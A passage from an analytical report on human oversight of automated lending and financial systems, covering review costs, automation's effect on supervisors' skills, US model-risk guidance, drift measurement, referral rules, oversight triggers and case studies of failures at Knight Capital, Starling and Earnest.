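Errors near the cut-off may cost the lender very little. An applicant with a true default risk of 7% brings an expected profit of only £50. If each borderline error costs the lender that much, 14 fewer errors are worth £700 a day, while 50 hours of review at £30 an hour cost £1,500. The review would lose the lender money. A wrongly refused applicant, however, may lose much more than £50. Reviewing cases with doubtful data can be more valuable, because the applicant's true risk may be far from the cut-off.

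Reviewers' accuracy also depends on how often they encounter errors. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people who labelled images missed a larger share of targets and raised fewer false alarms when targets were rare. In one of its studies, individuals missed more than half the targets when 10% of images contained one. The lender's reviewers might therefore perform differently on the full set of applications than on the borderline ones. Suppose that on the full set they caught only 40% of errors and mistakenly reversed only 2% of correct decisions. They would correct 80 errors and create 196, so reviewing every application would still leave more errors than reviewing none.

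Independent second opinions could help more. If three people judged each of the 500 borderline cases separately and the majority decided, they would correct about 39 errors and create only 3, and the reviews would take 150 hours in total. This assumes that their mistakes are unrelated, which is doubtful if all three see the same recommendation. The method also requires each person to catch more than half the errors. If each caught 40%, the majority would catch only 35%. The same problem appeared in the image study, where pooling judgements usually reduced mistakes but increased misses when targets were rare.

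Targeted review also leaves 140 errors among the 9,500 cases that nobody examines. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated a similar problem in the main US food-benefit programme. When staff reviewed only flagged cases, 21 jurisdictions reached the target if AI flagged all detectable errors, and 17 did if it flagged 60% of them. When staff also carried out ordinary reviews of unflagged cases, the figures were 27 and 25. The combined approach was more vulnerable to reviewers who failed to correct a flagged case, because nobody looked at that case again. A lender could guard against both problems by rechecking a small sample of referred and unreferred decisions.

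These figures don't apply to a reviewer who approves everything without looking. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) draws on work by Baum and Laux. They treat a person in the loop as part of the process that produces the decision, and a person on the loop as someone outside that process who can correct it. On this view, routine approval adds a step to the process but no oversight.

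### Why automation weakens its supervisors

The calculation also assumes that reviewers stay as good as they are now. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation itself makes this unlikely. The paper discusses industrial plants and aircraft, where designers automated whatever they could and left operators to watch for abnormal conditions and take over when they occurred.

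Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could keep their visual attention for no more than about half an hour on a source where little happened. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Taking over is difficult because operators learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and they forget what they seldom use. They also need time to understand its current state. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room up to half an hour early to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Bainbridge worried that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills they had gained from years of manual control, and that later generations would not have those skills. A lender could face the same problem when the credit officers who used to decide loans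 by hand retire.

Bainbridge's most serious objection is that a firm installs a computer because it decides better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its decisions. The operator cannot verify every calculation as it happens, and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. If the firm automated the task because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should override the computer's.

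Knowledge of a system's logic is more useful for deciding which inputs to question than for recalculating its outputs. Someone who had memorised the example lender's scorecard could recalculate every score, but software could do so faster and more reliably. A reviewer who knows that the score depends on estimated income can ask whether the estimate includes all the applicant's accounts.

Bainbridge proposed several design remedies. Alarms should detect rare events that someone must notice quickly, with further alarms in case the first ones fail. If shutting the process down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. A person can handle the shutdown if the process can safely wait several minutes. Failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the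 process. By this standard, a trading firm needs automatic limits even if its staff are attentive.

Systems should also make their failures obvious. Automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control. Suppose the example lender's software adjusted the cut-off every night to keep approvals at 60% of applications. If the credit agency's feed broke and missing figures made applicants look safer, the software would tighten the cut-off. The approval rate on the overseer's screen would stay at 60% while the lender approved the wrong people. An overseer who understood this would watch the cut-off and the number of missing values instead of the approval rate.

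Bainbridge thought that if a person must follow the details of a computer's decisions, the computer should use methods and work at a speed that the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. Rudin made a similar point 35 years later as part of her argument for interpretable models.

Bainbridge suggested that operators preserve their skills by controlling the process by hand for a short period in each shift or by practising on simulators. Training should teach general strategies, since nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Making the real system fail more often to keep operators alert would be a mistake, because they would stop trusting it. The systems that work best may need the most investment in training, since their operators get the least practice.

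Later evidence supports the concern. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a colonoscopy study. After doctors began using AI to detect precancerous growths, the detection rate in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so it doesn't prove that using AI caused the decline, and changes in the patients or in the doctors' effort could explain some of it.

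Gan and Gan also built a mathematical model of how much practice an organisation chooses to pay for. In their example, an organisation with an excellent automated checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works, compared with 86.8% for one with a weaker checker. The first organisation needs so little human skill in normal times that it keeps up no routine practice. When its checker fails, its staff initially detect only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% at the other organisation. The managers in the model foresee the loss of skill and accept it to save money, so warning them would not change their decision.

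Staff could partly make up for lost skill by being more suspicious. In the model, if staff at the first organisation accept false alarms on 20% of sound cases instead of 5%, their detection rate rises to 50.6%. At the example lender, staff with the same false-alarm rate would reverse nearly 2,000 correct decisions across a full day's applications.

Other industries set minimum levels of practice. A US nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence, and an airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within the previous 90 days. A lender could give each reviewer a weekly batch of old applications to decide without seeing the score. If the batch included cases with known errors, the lender could also check whether the reviewers really caught 60% of them.

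### Grading oversight by model risk

US bank regulators published two documents in 2026 that suggest different ways to decide how much control a system needs. In April, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 guidance on models. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, banks consider a model's inherent risk together with its exposure and purpose.

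Inherent risk comes from the model's complexity, its assumptions, the quality of its inputs and limits in its data. Exposure is how much the model's output affects the bank's business, which the bank can measure by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio. Purpose is how important the model's task is. Models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally count as riskier. Exposure and purpose together determine materiality. If a model is immaterial, the bank may only need to keep it on a list and check whether its use or performance changes.

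The example lender's two-input scorecard is simple, but it decides every loan, so its exposure is high. A boosted model with hundreds of trees that chooses which customers receive a marketing email has greater inherent risk but much lower exposure. A bank that looked only at complexity would supervise the marketing model more closely, when the scorecard needs closer supervision. The agencies also advise banks to assess models together, because several may depend on the same data or assumptions and fail at the same time.

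SR 26-2 gives a central role to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with relevant expertise, enough independence to stay objective and enough standing in the organisation to get a model changed. Suppose a validator at the example lender discovers that the software treats missing credit use as 0. Even though the validator has understood the system, the challenge is not effective if the business owner can ignore the finding and launch anyway.

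This approach requires someone to know a lot about a system's logic. A bank has to examine a model's assumptions and complexity to grade its inherent risk, and a validator has to understand a design to criticise it. Where examining a model's theory is impractical, the agencies let validators use measures of interpretability or compare the model with others. Vendors may withhold their code, but banks should still understand a vendor model's design, development data and performance. People who use a model's output need to understand its limitations, which requires less knowledge than understanding how it calculates a score.

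The guidance is not binding, and supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with it. They may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. In August the OCC and the FDIC also told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). Examiners may therefore be less likely to object to weak oversight that has not yet threatened a bank's finances.

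SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agents. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objected that examiners would still ask banks how they monitor, test and challenge these systems.

### Grading oversight by consequences

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for bank examiners dated 4 November, mainly covers systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. The OCC uses "super intelligence" to mean the technologies that US law previously called artificial intelligence, along with their promise and rapidly advancing capabilities, rather than machines that surpass people.

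The framework suggests that banks may classify uses by their potential consequences, how far the bank lets the system act on its behalf (the "transfer of agency") and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. SR 26-2 might not cover that simple system even if it were not an agent, because the guidance's definition of a model excludes fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them.

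According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework uses "in the loop" and "on the loop" in their usual senses, but specifies that a person on the loop needs both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. Banks may set the level of human involvement based on factors such as consequences, autonomy, reversibility and volume. They may also document in advance what a system is permitted to do and when human review or suspension is needed.

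The OCC's framework has even less force than SR 26-2. It creates no expectations for banks, and according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves with it. Banks can still use it to learn what examiners may ask.

Classifying a system by its consequences seems to require little knowledge of its logic. A risk manager can read a payment agent's permissions, see that it may send up to £50,000 without approval, and put it under strict control without knowing how it chooses a payee. Morrison Foerster lists explainability as only one of several factors a bank may consider, alongside reversibility, autonomy and the scope of the system's permissions.

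But estimating the consequences of a failure requires knowing something about how the system can fail. If the risk manager at the example lender thinks errors are isolated, they will expect a mistake to cause one bad loan at worst. Someone who knows how the software treats missing data on credit use can see that one broken feed could affect every application that day. The two might therefore classify the same system differently.

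If the degree of human oversight is a criterion for rating a system's risk, a bank might give the system a lower rating because people review its decisions, then use that rating to justify spending less on the reviewers. The review may not have been reducing risk in the first place. At the example lender, reviewers raised the number of wrong decisions from 200 to 570 when they checked everything. A bank can avoid this problem by first rating the system as if nobody reviewed it, and lowering the rating only after tests show that its reviewers correct more harm than they cause.

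## How can overseers foresee the cases a model will get wrong?

Staff can predict many failures, including the example lender's mishandling of missing credit-use figures. They can predict some from the system's logic, but others only from process information, such as the dates of the training data.

### Failures that staff can predict

A model's operating range is the cases and conditions in which people have tested it and found it reliable. Suppose the example lender built its scorecard on borrowers who earned up to £6,000 a month, then began advertising to higher earners. An applicant with £12,000 a month who uses 90% of her credit limit has log-odds of −2.0 − 6.0 + 1.8 = −6.2, or a default probability of 0.2%. The training data contains no comparable borrower to support that estimate. Process information reveals the problem because the records of the training data show the range of incomes,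 which the formula does not. Knowing the system's logic helps staff predict what the model will do outside its range. A weighted sum keeps lowering the estimated risk as income rises, whereas a model made of decision trees would treat this applicant like the highest earners in its training data.

A model can also lack a relevant fact. The US government paused federal student loan payments for 43 months from the start of the pandemic, then kept missed payments off credit reports for another year. *Liberty Street Economics' Credit Score Impacts from Past Due Student Loan Payments (2025)*, from the New York Fed's research blog, estimates that 9.7 million borrowers were behind on their student loans when that year ended. Meanwhile, the median score of borrowers who had been behind in 2019 had risen by 103 points. Missed payments reappeared on credit reports in early 2025, and more than 2.2 million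 people's scores fell by over 100 points, according to *Liberty Street Economics' Student Loan Delinquencies Are Back, and Credit Scores Take a Tumble (2025)*. About 2.4 million of the newly delinquent borrowers had scored above 620, and many of them would have qualified for new loans.

A lender's list of inputs would not have revealed this gap, because the list included missed payments throughout. To spot it, overseers would have needed process information about how the records reached the credit reference agencies. The list is enough in simpler cases, such as when an applicant lost her job last week.

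Drift is a change over time in the incoming cases, or in the relation between inputs and outcomes. If the example lender advertises on a student website, its applicants become younger and poorer. If energy bills rise by £100 a month, a household with the same income and card debt becomes riskier, but its score stays the same. Staff can use process information, especially the dates of the training data, to identify conditions that the training data does not cover. They can use system logic to estimate how much a change matters. If £100 of extra bills affects risk as much as a £100 drop in income, the scorecard's weights imply that the odds of default rise by about 5%.

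Inputs can also break or arrive late. For about three weeks in 2022, the credit reference agency Equifax calculated some inputs from a fixed date instead of the current one. The US consumer finance regulator, the CFPB (2025), reports that over 600,000 people received scores at least 10 points too low. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Equifax Pays Penalty to Resolve Allegations that it Provided Inaccurate Consumer Reports* reports that lenders and insurers priced some loans on the wrong scores. A lender that knows which inputs depend on the date can keep a few invented applicants on file, score them every morning and check that their scores change as expected. Staff can use process information, such as a supplier's schedule of code changes, to decide when to check most carefully.

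Customers may adapt to a model once they learn which inputs improve their result. The applicant with £2,000 a month and 40% credit use could borrow from her brother to reduce her card debt to 27% of her limit. Her score would fall from 10.0% to 7.9% and the lender would approve her, although she would owe as much as before. Similarly, a fraudster who discovers that a bank holds payments above £10,000 can send £9,900. Staff who understand the system's logic can find this weakness by going through the inputs and asking which ones a customer could easily change without becoming any safer.

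Finally, a model may predict something other than what the firm wants. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) explains that default usually means missing three payments in a 12-month cycle. A borrower who misses three payments but later repays everything therefore counts as a default. One who repays in the second month counts as a success, even though they pay the lender very little interest.

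In *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021) studied a British high-cost lender whose human examiners decided applications. The lender judged examiners on a short-term outcome rather than long-run profit. Their decisions were biased against immigrants and older applicants when measured by long-run profit, but showed no bias when measured by the short-term outcome. The researchers concluded that a decision rule based on machine-learning predictions of long-run profit could raise profits and remove the bias. A model trained on the short-term outcome could repeat the examiners' mistake. Staff would find this problem in process information, because developers choose the target before they fit a formula.

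### Measuring drift

Lenders want to know that their applicants have changed before the defaults arrive. They therefore compare current applicants with those on whom they built the model, usually with the population stability index (PSI). Staff sort applicants into groups by score or by one input, then calculate

PSI = Σ (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share ÷ expected share)

In this example, the lender groups applicants by the percentage of their credit limit that they use. A group's expected share is its share of applicants when the lender built the model.

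| Credit use | Expected share | Actual share | Difference | ln(actual ÷ expected) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 50% | 40% | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| 30% to 60% | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Over 60% | 20% | 30% | +0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | | 0.063 |

By convention, firms take no action when the PSI is below 0.10, investigate when it is from 0.10 to 0.25, and may rebuild the model when it is higher. The example lender would therefore do nothing, even though its share of heavy card users has grown by half.

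Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace these thresholds to an example that Lewis published in 1994. The thresholds take no account of sample size or of how large a shift the lender can tolerate. When the researchers simulated samples of 50 borrowers in ten equal groups, the PSI reached 0.25 in about 24% of samples even though the population had not changed. With 500 borrowers and a moderate shift, it reached 0.25 in only 0.03% of samples. That shift had a true PSI of 0.1, and the larger samples measured it more accurately, so they rarely overstated it enough to reach 0.25. Whether such a shift justifies a new model depends on its effect on losses.

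With 10,000 applicants in three groups, chance alone would give the example lender an average PSI of about 0.0002, so its value of 0.063 almost certainly reflects a real change. Ordinary significance tests are no better for deciding whether a change matters, because in large samples they detect even trivial changes. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers moves from 50% to 50.5%, and a standard test rejects the hypothesis that the population is stable.

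Potgieter and colleagues propose first choosing the largest tolerable shift, such as five percentage points in any group, then testing whether the actual shift exceeds it. The share of heavy card users at the example lender has risen by ten points, so staff would investigate. A senior manager can also understand and challenge a five-point limit more easily than a PSI of 0.10.

Staff still have to find out why the shares moved. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a new credit provider that runs credit checks on the whole population for marketing. Each check adds a credit enquiry to a potential customer's record, which makes the customer look riskier although nobody's risk has changed. Two inputs can also shift in ways that cancel out in the average score, so a lender should track each input as well as the score.

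The population stability index (PSI) cannot detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. When energy bills rise, more borrowers may default even though applicants' incomes and card debts look the same as before. The lender can see the change only in outcomes, and small samples are unreliable. Among 100 customers who each have a 5% risk of default, the lender should expect five defaults, but eight would not be surprising.

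### Deciding which cases to refer

A firm can use Chow's rule (1970) to decide which individual cases to refer. It estimates the expected cost of each possible decision, including referral, and chooses the one with the lowest. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification (2020)* sets out the rule for cases with two possible outcomes. If every wrong decision costs 1 and a referral costs *c*, the firm refers a case when the probability of either outcome lies between *c* and 1 − *c*. With *c* = 0.2, it would refer cases where that probability is between 20% and 80%.

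A lender's two kinds of error have very different costs. Suppose an applicant asks the example lender for £6,250 instead of £5,000, and profits and losses grow in proportion. A default now costs £5,750 and a lost good customer £500. A review costs £400 on average, including the errors that reviewers still make. At default probability *p*, the expected costs are:

- approve: 5,750*p*
- decline: 500(1 − *p*)
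- refer: 400

Approval is cheaper than referral when *p* is below 400/5,750, or about 7%. Refusal is cheaper than referral when *p* is above 1 − 400/500, or 20%. The lender should refer applicants between those two values. For the applicant at 10%, approval costs £575, refusal £450 and referral £400, so the lender should refer her to a person.

Review saves only £50 compared with refusal, and the result depends heavily on how good the reviewers are. If a review cost more than £460, the lender would refer nobody, because either approval or refusal would always be cheaper. If better reviewers brought the cost down to £300, the lender should refer everyone between about 5% and 40%. A few minutes of a reviewer's time costs only a few pounds, so most of the £400 comes from errors that remain after review, which the lender can estimate only by testing its reviewers.

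Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are correct, and it performs poorly when they contain significant errors, according to research cited in *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option (2010)*. The version above also assumes that a review is equally useful for every applicant. But two applicants may both score 10%, one because the software missed income in a second bank account and the other because she has heavy debts. A reviewer can correct the missing income but may have nothing to add about the debts.

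A method called learning to defer sends a case to a person when past data suggest that the person is more likely than the model to be right. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and Jesus, 2024) describes a version developed for fraud detection at the software company Feedzai. The system predicts the probability that a person will misjudge a case, then assigns cases to keep the total cost of errors low without exceeding any analyst's capacity. It needs only one analyst's opinion on each training case, whereas earlier methods needed every analyst's.

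In tests with teams of nine synthetic analysts, the system reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. The tests could not show how real people would respond to reviewing mostly difficult cases. Learned referral also assumes that future cases and reviewers will resemble those in the records, and that the records show who was right. A bank often learns whether a payment was fraudulent, but the example lender rarely learns whether it was right to decline an applicant.

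Conformal prediction gives a set of possible outcomes instead of a single answer, and guarantees how often the set will contain the true outcome. Suppose the example lender ranks 99 past defaulters from highest estimated risk to lowest, and the 90th has an estimated risk of 5%. A new defaulter from the same population is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the enlarged ranking, so there is a 90% chance that her estimated risk is at least 5%. The lender also ranks 99 borrowers who repaid, from lowest estimated risk to highest, and the 90th has an estimated risk of 12%.

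The lender now treats default as possible for anyone at 5% or more, and repayment as possible for anyone at 12% or less. It approves applicants below 5%, declines those above 12%, and refers those from 5% to 12% for review because it treats both outcomes as possible for them. If the assumption holds, the lender can expect to approve no more than 10% of future defaulters without review.

The separate rankings matter because the standard guarantee, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction (2024)* calls marginal, holds only on average across all cases. If 5% of borrowers defaulted, a lender could predict repayment for everyone and be right 95% of the time while missing every defaulter. Even with separate rankings, the missed defaulters might be concentrated in one group, such as the self-employed.

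Conformal prediction assumes exchangeability, which means that shuffling past and new cases together would not change their statistical pattern. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) point out in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* that drift breaks this assumption. The guarantee can then quickly collapse, according to *Robust Validation* (2020). Barber and colleagues reduce the damage by weighting some past cases, such as recent ones, more heavily. This is difficult for a lender, whose most recent borrowers have not had time to default. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) uses new cases whose outcomes are still unknown, which suits lending better. But loan applications with unknown outcomes cannot show that people with the same income and debts have become riskier.

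### Errors that come with no warning

All of these methods can miss an error that the model makes confidently. Suppose the credit agency's record fails to arrive for the applicant with £2,000 a month and 40% credit use, so her score is 4.7% instead of 10.0%. Chow's rule approves her because 4.7% is below 7%, and the conformal rule approves her because it is below 5%. Learned referral would probably let her through too, unless its training records included similar faults that a reviewer had corrected.

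*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between referring ambiguous cases and referring novel ones, which differ too much from the training data. A novelty check would catch the applicant who earns £12,000 a month, even though the scorecard rates her as very safe. It would not catch the applicant with the missing record, because many people earn £2,000 and owe nothing on their cards.

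The PSI would not detect the fault either. If the fault affected a random 1% of applicants, the PSI for credit use would be about 0.0001, which is less than chance alone would usually produce. These tools use only the record and the score, and the fault makes the record look ordinary and the score look safe.

The example lender has two ways to find such errors. Staff who know how the software handles missing data can refer every applicant whose record is missing, whatever the score. To find faults nobody has thought of, the lender can compare a random sample of automatic approvals with the original documents. If staff check 300 approvals and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of approvals are wrong. The documents must come from outside the system, because a reviewer who sees only the recorded zero will agree with the model's decision.

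### The pandemic and a later episode

The 2020 pandemic put many models outside their operating ranges at once. When the Bank of England surveyed banks about their use of machine learning in August 2020, around 35% reported that the pandemic had harmed their models' performance (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020, *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*). The paper attributes this to large economic changes, such as rising unemployment and mortgage forbearance, in which lenders let borrowers delay payments. Both the incoming data and the statistical relations within them changed, and banks had to recalibrate traditional models too.

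The survey in the Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) covered 26 banks with about 88% of UK bank assets, so 35% represents about nine banks. The answers did not show how much performance had fallen or how much the affected models mattered to each bank. Many loans made that spring were also too recent to have defaulted by August. The Bank concluded that firms needed more continuous monitoring, because validating a model once cannot detect later changes.

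Staff who knew that their model's training data came from years of low unemployment could have predicted that a severe recession would make the model unreliable, even though no knowledge of the model would have helped them predict the pandemic itself. When lenders began to let borrowers delay payments, staff could also have predicted that a clean payment record would become a weaker sign that a borrower would repay. Bholat and colleagues note that such knowledge can be harder for banks to get about models they have bought.

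The pandemic also affected the data for later models. Under the Bounce Back Loan scheme, banks lent to businesses without assessing their creditworthiness, and the government guaranteed the loans in full. A validator who finds these loans in a training set should check whether they resemble the loans the new model will score.

A model that automatically adjusts to economic changes can fail in the opposite way, by reacting too strongly. Upstart, a US company whose models assess borrowers for banks and investors, reported such an episode in 2025. The share of applications that became loans fell from 23.9% in the second quarter to 20.6% in the third, according to *Upstart's UPST Earnings Call Transcript (2025)*. At the second-quarter rate, the company would have made roughly 69,000 more loans in the third quarter.

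Upstart executives said the company's models had responded to signs of economic stress that later subsided, and the chief executive said they were "maybe overreacting". The chief technology officer attributed the change partly to real volatility and partly to the model's design and chance variation in the data. He expected changes to the calibration method to halve the unwanted monthly swings. *American Banker's Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals (2025)* reports that lending was $2.9 billion, below the $3.3 billion analysts expected. *Bloomberg Government's Lending Platform Upstart Sued Again Over AI Performance on Risks (2026)* reports that an investor later sued, alleging that the company had calibrated its model too conservatively.

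Upstart's managers chose to follow the model because, according to the chief financial officer, they believed AI models handled a changing economy better than human intuition. They may have been right. The chief executive argued that overreacting is better than underreacting, and the company cannot learn from loans it did not make whether its caution was justified. But someone who knew how the model used economic signals could at least have predicted that a brief rise in those signals would reduce lending, and decided beforehand how large a fall in lending to accept.

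### Setting triggers

A trigger is a condition fixed in advance that obliges a named person to intervene or investigate. It saves staff from arguing about what counts as serious while the problem is growing. The threshold should be high enough to avoid constant false alarms. If the example lender checked 20 independent signals a day and each had a 1% chance of a false alarm, staff would investigate a false alarm about once every five days.

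Some thresholds follow from simple statistics. If 2% of borrowers normally miss their first payment, a lender that makes 6,000 loans in one day can expect about 120 missed first payments, with a standard deviation of about 11. A threshold of 153 is three standard deviations above the expected number, so missed payments will rarely reach it by chance. If staff recheck 500 automatic approvals a week and normally find 10 errors, finding 20 would be a strong sign that the error rate has risen. Other thresholds depend on money. For example, the 8% cut-off is too high if the profit on a repaid £5,000 loan falls to £300.

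The table lists triggers for the example lender. The numbers are illustrative, and a real lender would set them from its own records.

| Signal | Threshold | Person | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-use figure missing from an application | Any case | Case reviewer | Obtain the figure before deciding |
| Credit-use figures missing across applications | More than 2% in an hour | Business owner | Stop automatic approvals; use the fallback process |
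| Income above the range in the training data | More than £6,000 a month | Case reviewer | Decide without the score |
| Score on a £6,250 loan | Between 7% and 20% | Case reviewer | Check income and debts against documents |
| Share of applicants in any credit-use group | Five points from the expected share over a week | Independent validator | Find the cause within five working days; recommend limits on use if risk has changed |
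| Daily approval rate | Five points from the average of the previous four weeks | Business owner | Check feeds, rules and recent code changes the same day; pause if the cause is unknown |
| Missed first payments | 153 or more from one day's 6,000 loans | Business owner | Lower the cut-off while the validator compares scores with outcomes |
| Errors in rechecked automatic approvals | 20 or more among 500 in a week | Independent validator | Look for a shared cause; advise the business owner whether to pause |
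| Card debt reduced by more than half in the week before applying | Twice the usual share of applicants | Business owner | Refer these applicants; test a six-month average of credit use as the input |
| Profit on repaid £5,000 loans | Below £300 on average over a quarter | Business owner | Recalculate the cut-off; review what the model predicts |
| Announced change to payment rules, credit reporting or a data feed | Any announcement | Compliance officer for rules; business owner for feeds | List the affected inputs and test the system before the change takes effect |
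| Any trigger without a documented response | Two working days | Senior manager | Decide whether the system may keep running |

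## What had overseers not understood when automated systems failed?

A trigger is useful only if the person responsible notices it, knows what to do and does it. Regulators have published accounts of such failures at five financial firms: Knight Capital, a US broker; Citigroup's London trading arm; Starling, a British digital bank; Two Sigma, a US hedge fund manager; and Earnest, a US student lender. Some overseers lacked a crucial fact about the system. In other cases, people had reported the weakness long before, but nobody with the power to fix it did so in time.

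### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer a way to tell these problems apart. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person needs four things to oversee a system effectively, and that these four are enough: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power means being able to change what the system does or limit its effects. A person lacks it if their only stop button is broken, or if they can only object and colleagues ignore their objections by default. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to act well. Self-control means being able to choose an action and carry it out, which is hard for someone who is exhausted or whose job is so dull that their mind wanders. Having fitting intentions means wanting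 to reduce the risk and giving proper weight to other people's interests.

Epistemic access includes knowing a system's logic, its current state, which interventions are possible and what each would do. It need not be complete, as long as the person knows enough to reduce the risk.

On this account, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. A firm may name an executive as accountable for a system, but an executive who did not know it was failing would not be morally responsible for the failure. That seems too lenient if the executive could easily have asked.

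The conditions can be met to different degrees, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately don't specify how much knowledge or power is enough. The conditions are therefore useful as a checklist but hard to test as a theory, because after any failure someone can conclude that one of them was not sufficiently met.

The five cases come from enforcement actions, so they are not a representative sample. Regulators pursue failures that are large or break the law, and a fault that an overseer stops within a minute rarely appears in a public notice. The cases therefore cannot show how often overseers' ignorance causes failures or their knowledge prevents them. All five firms settled. Knight and Two Sigma neither admitted nor denied the findings, and Earnest denies the allegations against it. The failures at Knight, Citigroup and Starling also involved ordinary software, so they are weak evidence about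 the particular difficulty of understanding machine learning.

### Facts that staff did not know

Knight lost more than $460 million in August 2012 because its software kept filling orders that it had already filled. Its order router, SMARS, filled customers' orders by sending smaller orders to exchanges. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the router still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the software without retesting Power Peg, which could then keep sending orders indefinitely.

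In late July 2012 Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work because no written procedure required it.

From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's software sent a group of staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. When the market opened at 9:30, orders with the reused setting activated Power Peg on the eighth server. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced over 4 million trades.

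Senior staff saw a large position building as soon as the market opened. Their monitoring screen raised no alerts and did not display limits, so a viewer had to know already that the account had a $2 million limit. The account also collected trades from several sources, which made it hard to tell where the position came from. The technology team searched for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers also still held Power Peg, so the fault spread to them.

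The staff did not know that one server lacked the new code (process information) or that the old code no longer stopped (part of the system's logic). Someone who knew both facts could have predicted that removing the new code would make things worse. But nobody needed either fact to disconnect the router, because a small fraction of the roughly $6.65 billion in unwanted positions that Knight ended up with would have been reason enough. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute over 45 minutes. The SEC found that the technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

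A control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it could also have caught the fault, whatever its cause. Knight had reason to look for such gaps because in October 2011 one of its desks had accidentally used test data to produce live price quotes, at a cost of nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not check whether others could send erroneous orders. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay a $12 million penalty.

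Starling's failure lasted much longer because its system did too little rather than too much. Banks must not serve people whose assets the government has frozen, so Starling's software compared its customers with the official UK list of those people. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) on Starling reports that from July 2017 a configuration error limited the comparison to listed people with UK citizenship or residence. They made up 39 of the 3,088 people on the list.

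Compliance and risk staff were responsible for checking that the screening worked. In January 2023 they began a full review and discovered that the system had produced no sanctions alerts about individual customers for seven months. Starling corrected the error on 10 February and rescreened 3.5 million customers, which generated about 48,000 alerts. An alert is only a possible match, but at least one person on the sanctions list had opened an account.

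Nobody had noticed the lack of alerts because Starling did not track how many the system raised. It also had no record of testing the screening. Without knowing how the software matched names, a reviewer could have invented a customer with the details of someone on the list and checked whether the system raised an alert. If the reviewer had picked the person at random, the test would have had a 98.7% chance of exposing the fault.

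The Earnest case involves knowledge of a system's logic more directly. The settlement document, the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, alleges that until September 2017 Earnest's scorecard for refinancing student loans used the average default rate at the applicant's university, and that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones.

This scorecard was readable because people had chosen its inputs and weights. A compliance officer who read the list of inputs could have suspected that a university's default rate was a stand-in for race. To find out, Earnest would have had to compare its models' results across groups, which it allegedly never did. Its policy also required staff to certify to the compliance officer that any new lending criterion was fair, but the officer never received a certificate. As at Starling, the warning sign was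 the absence of something expected.

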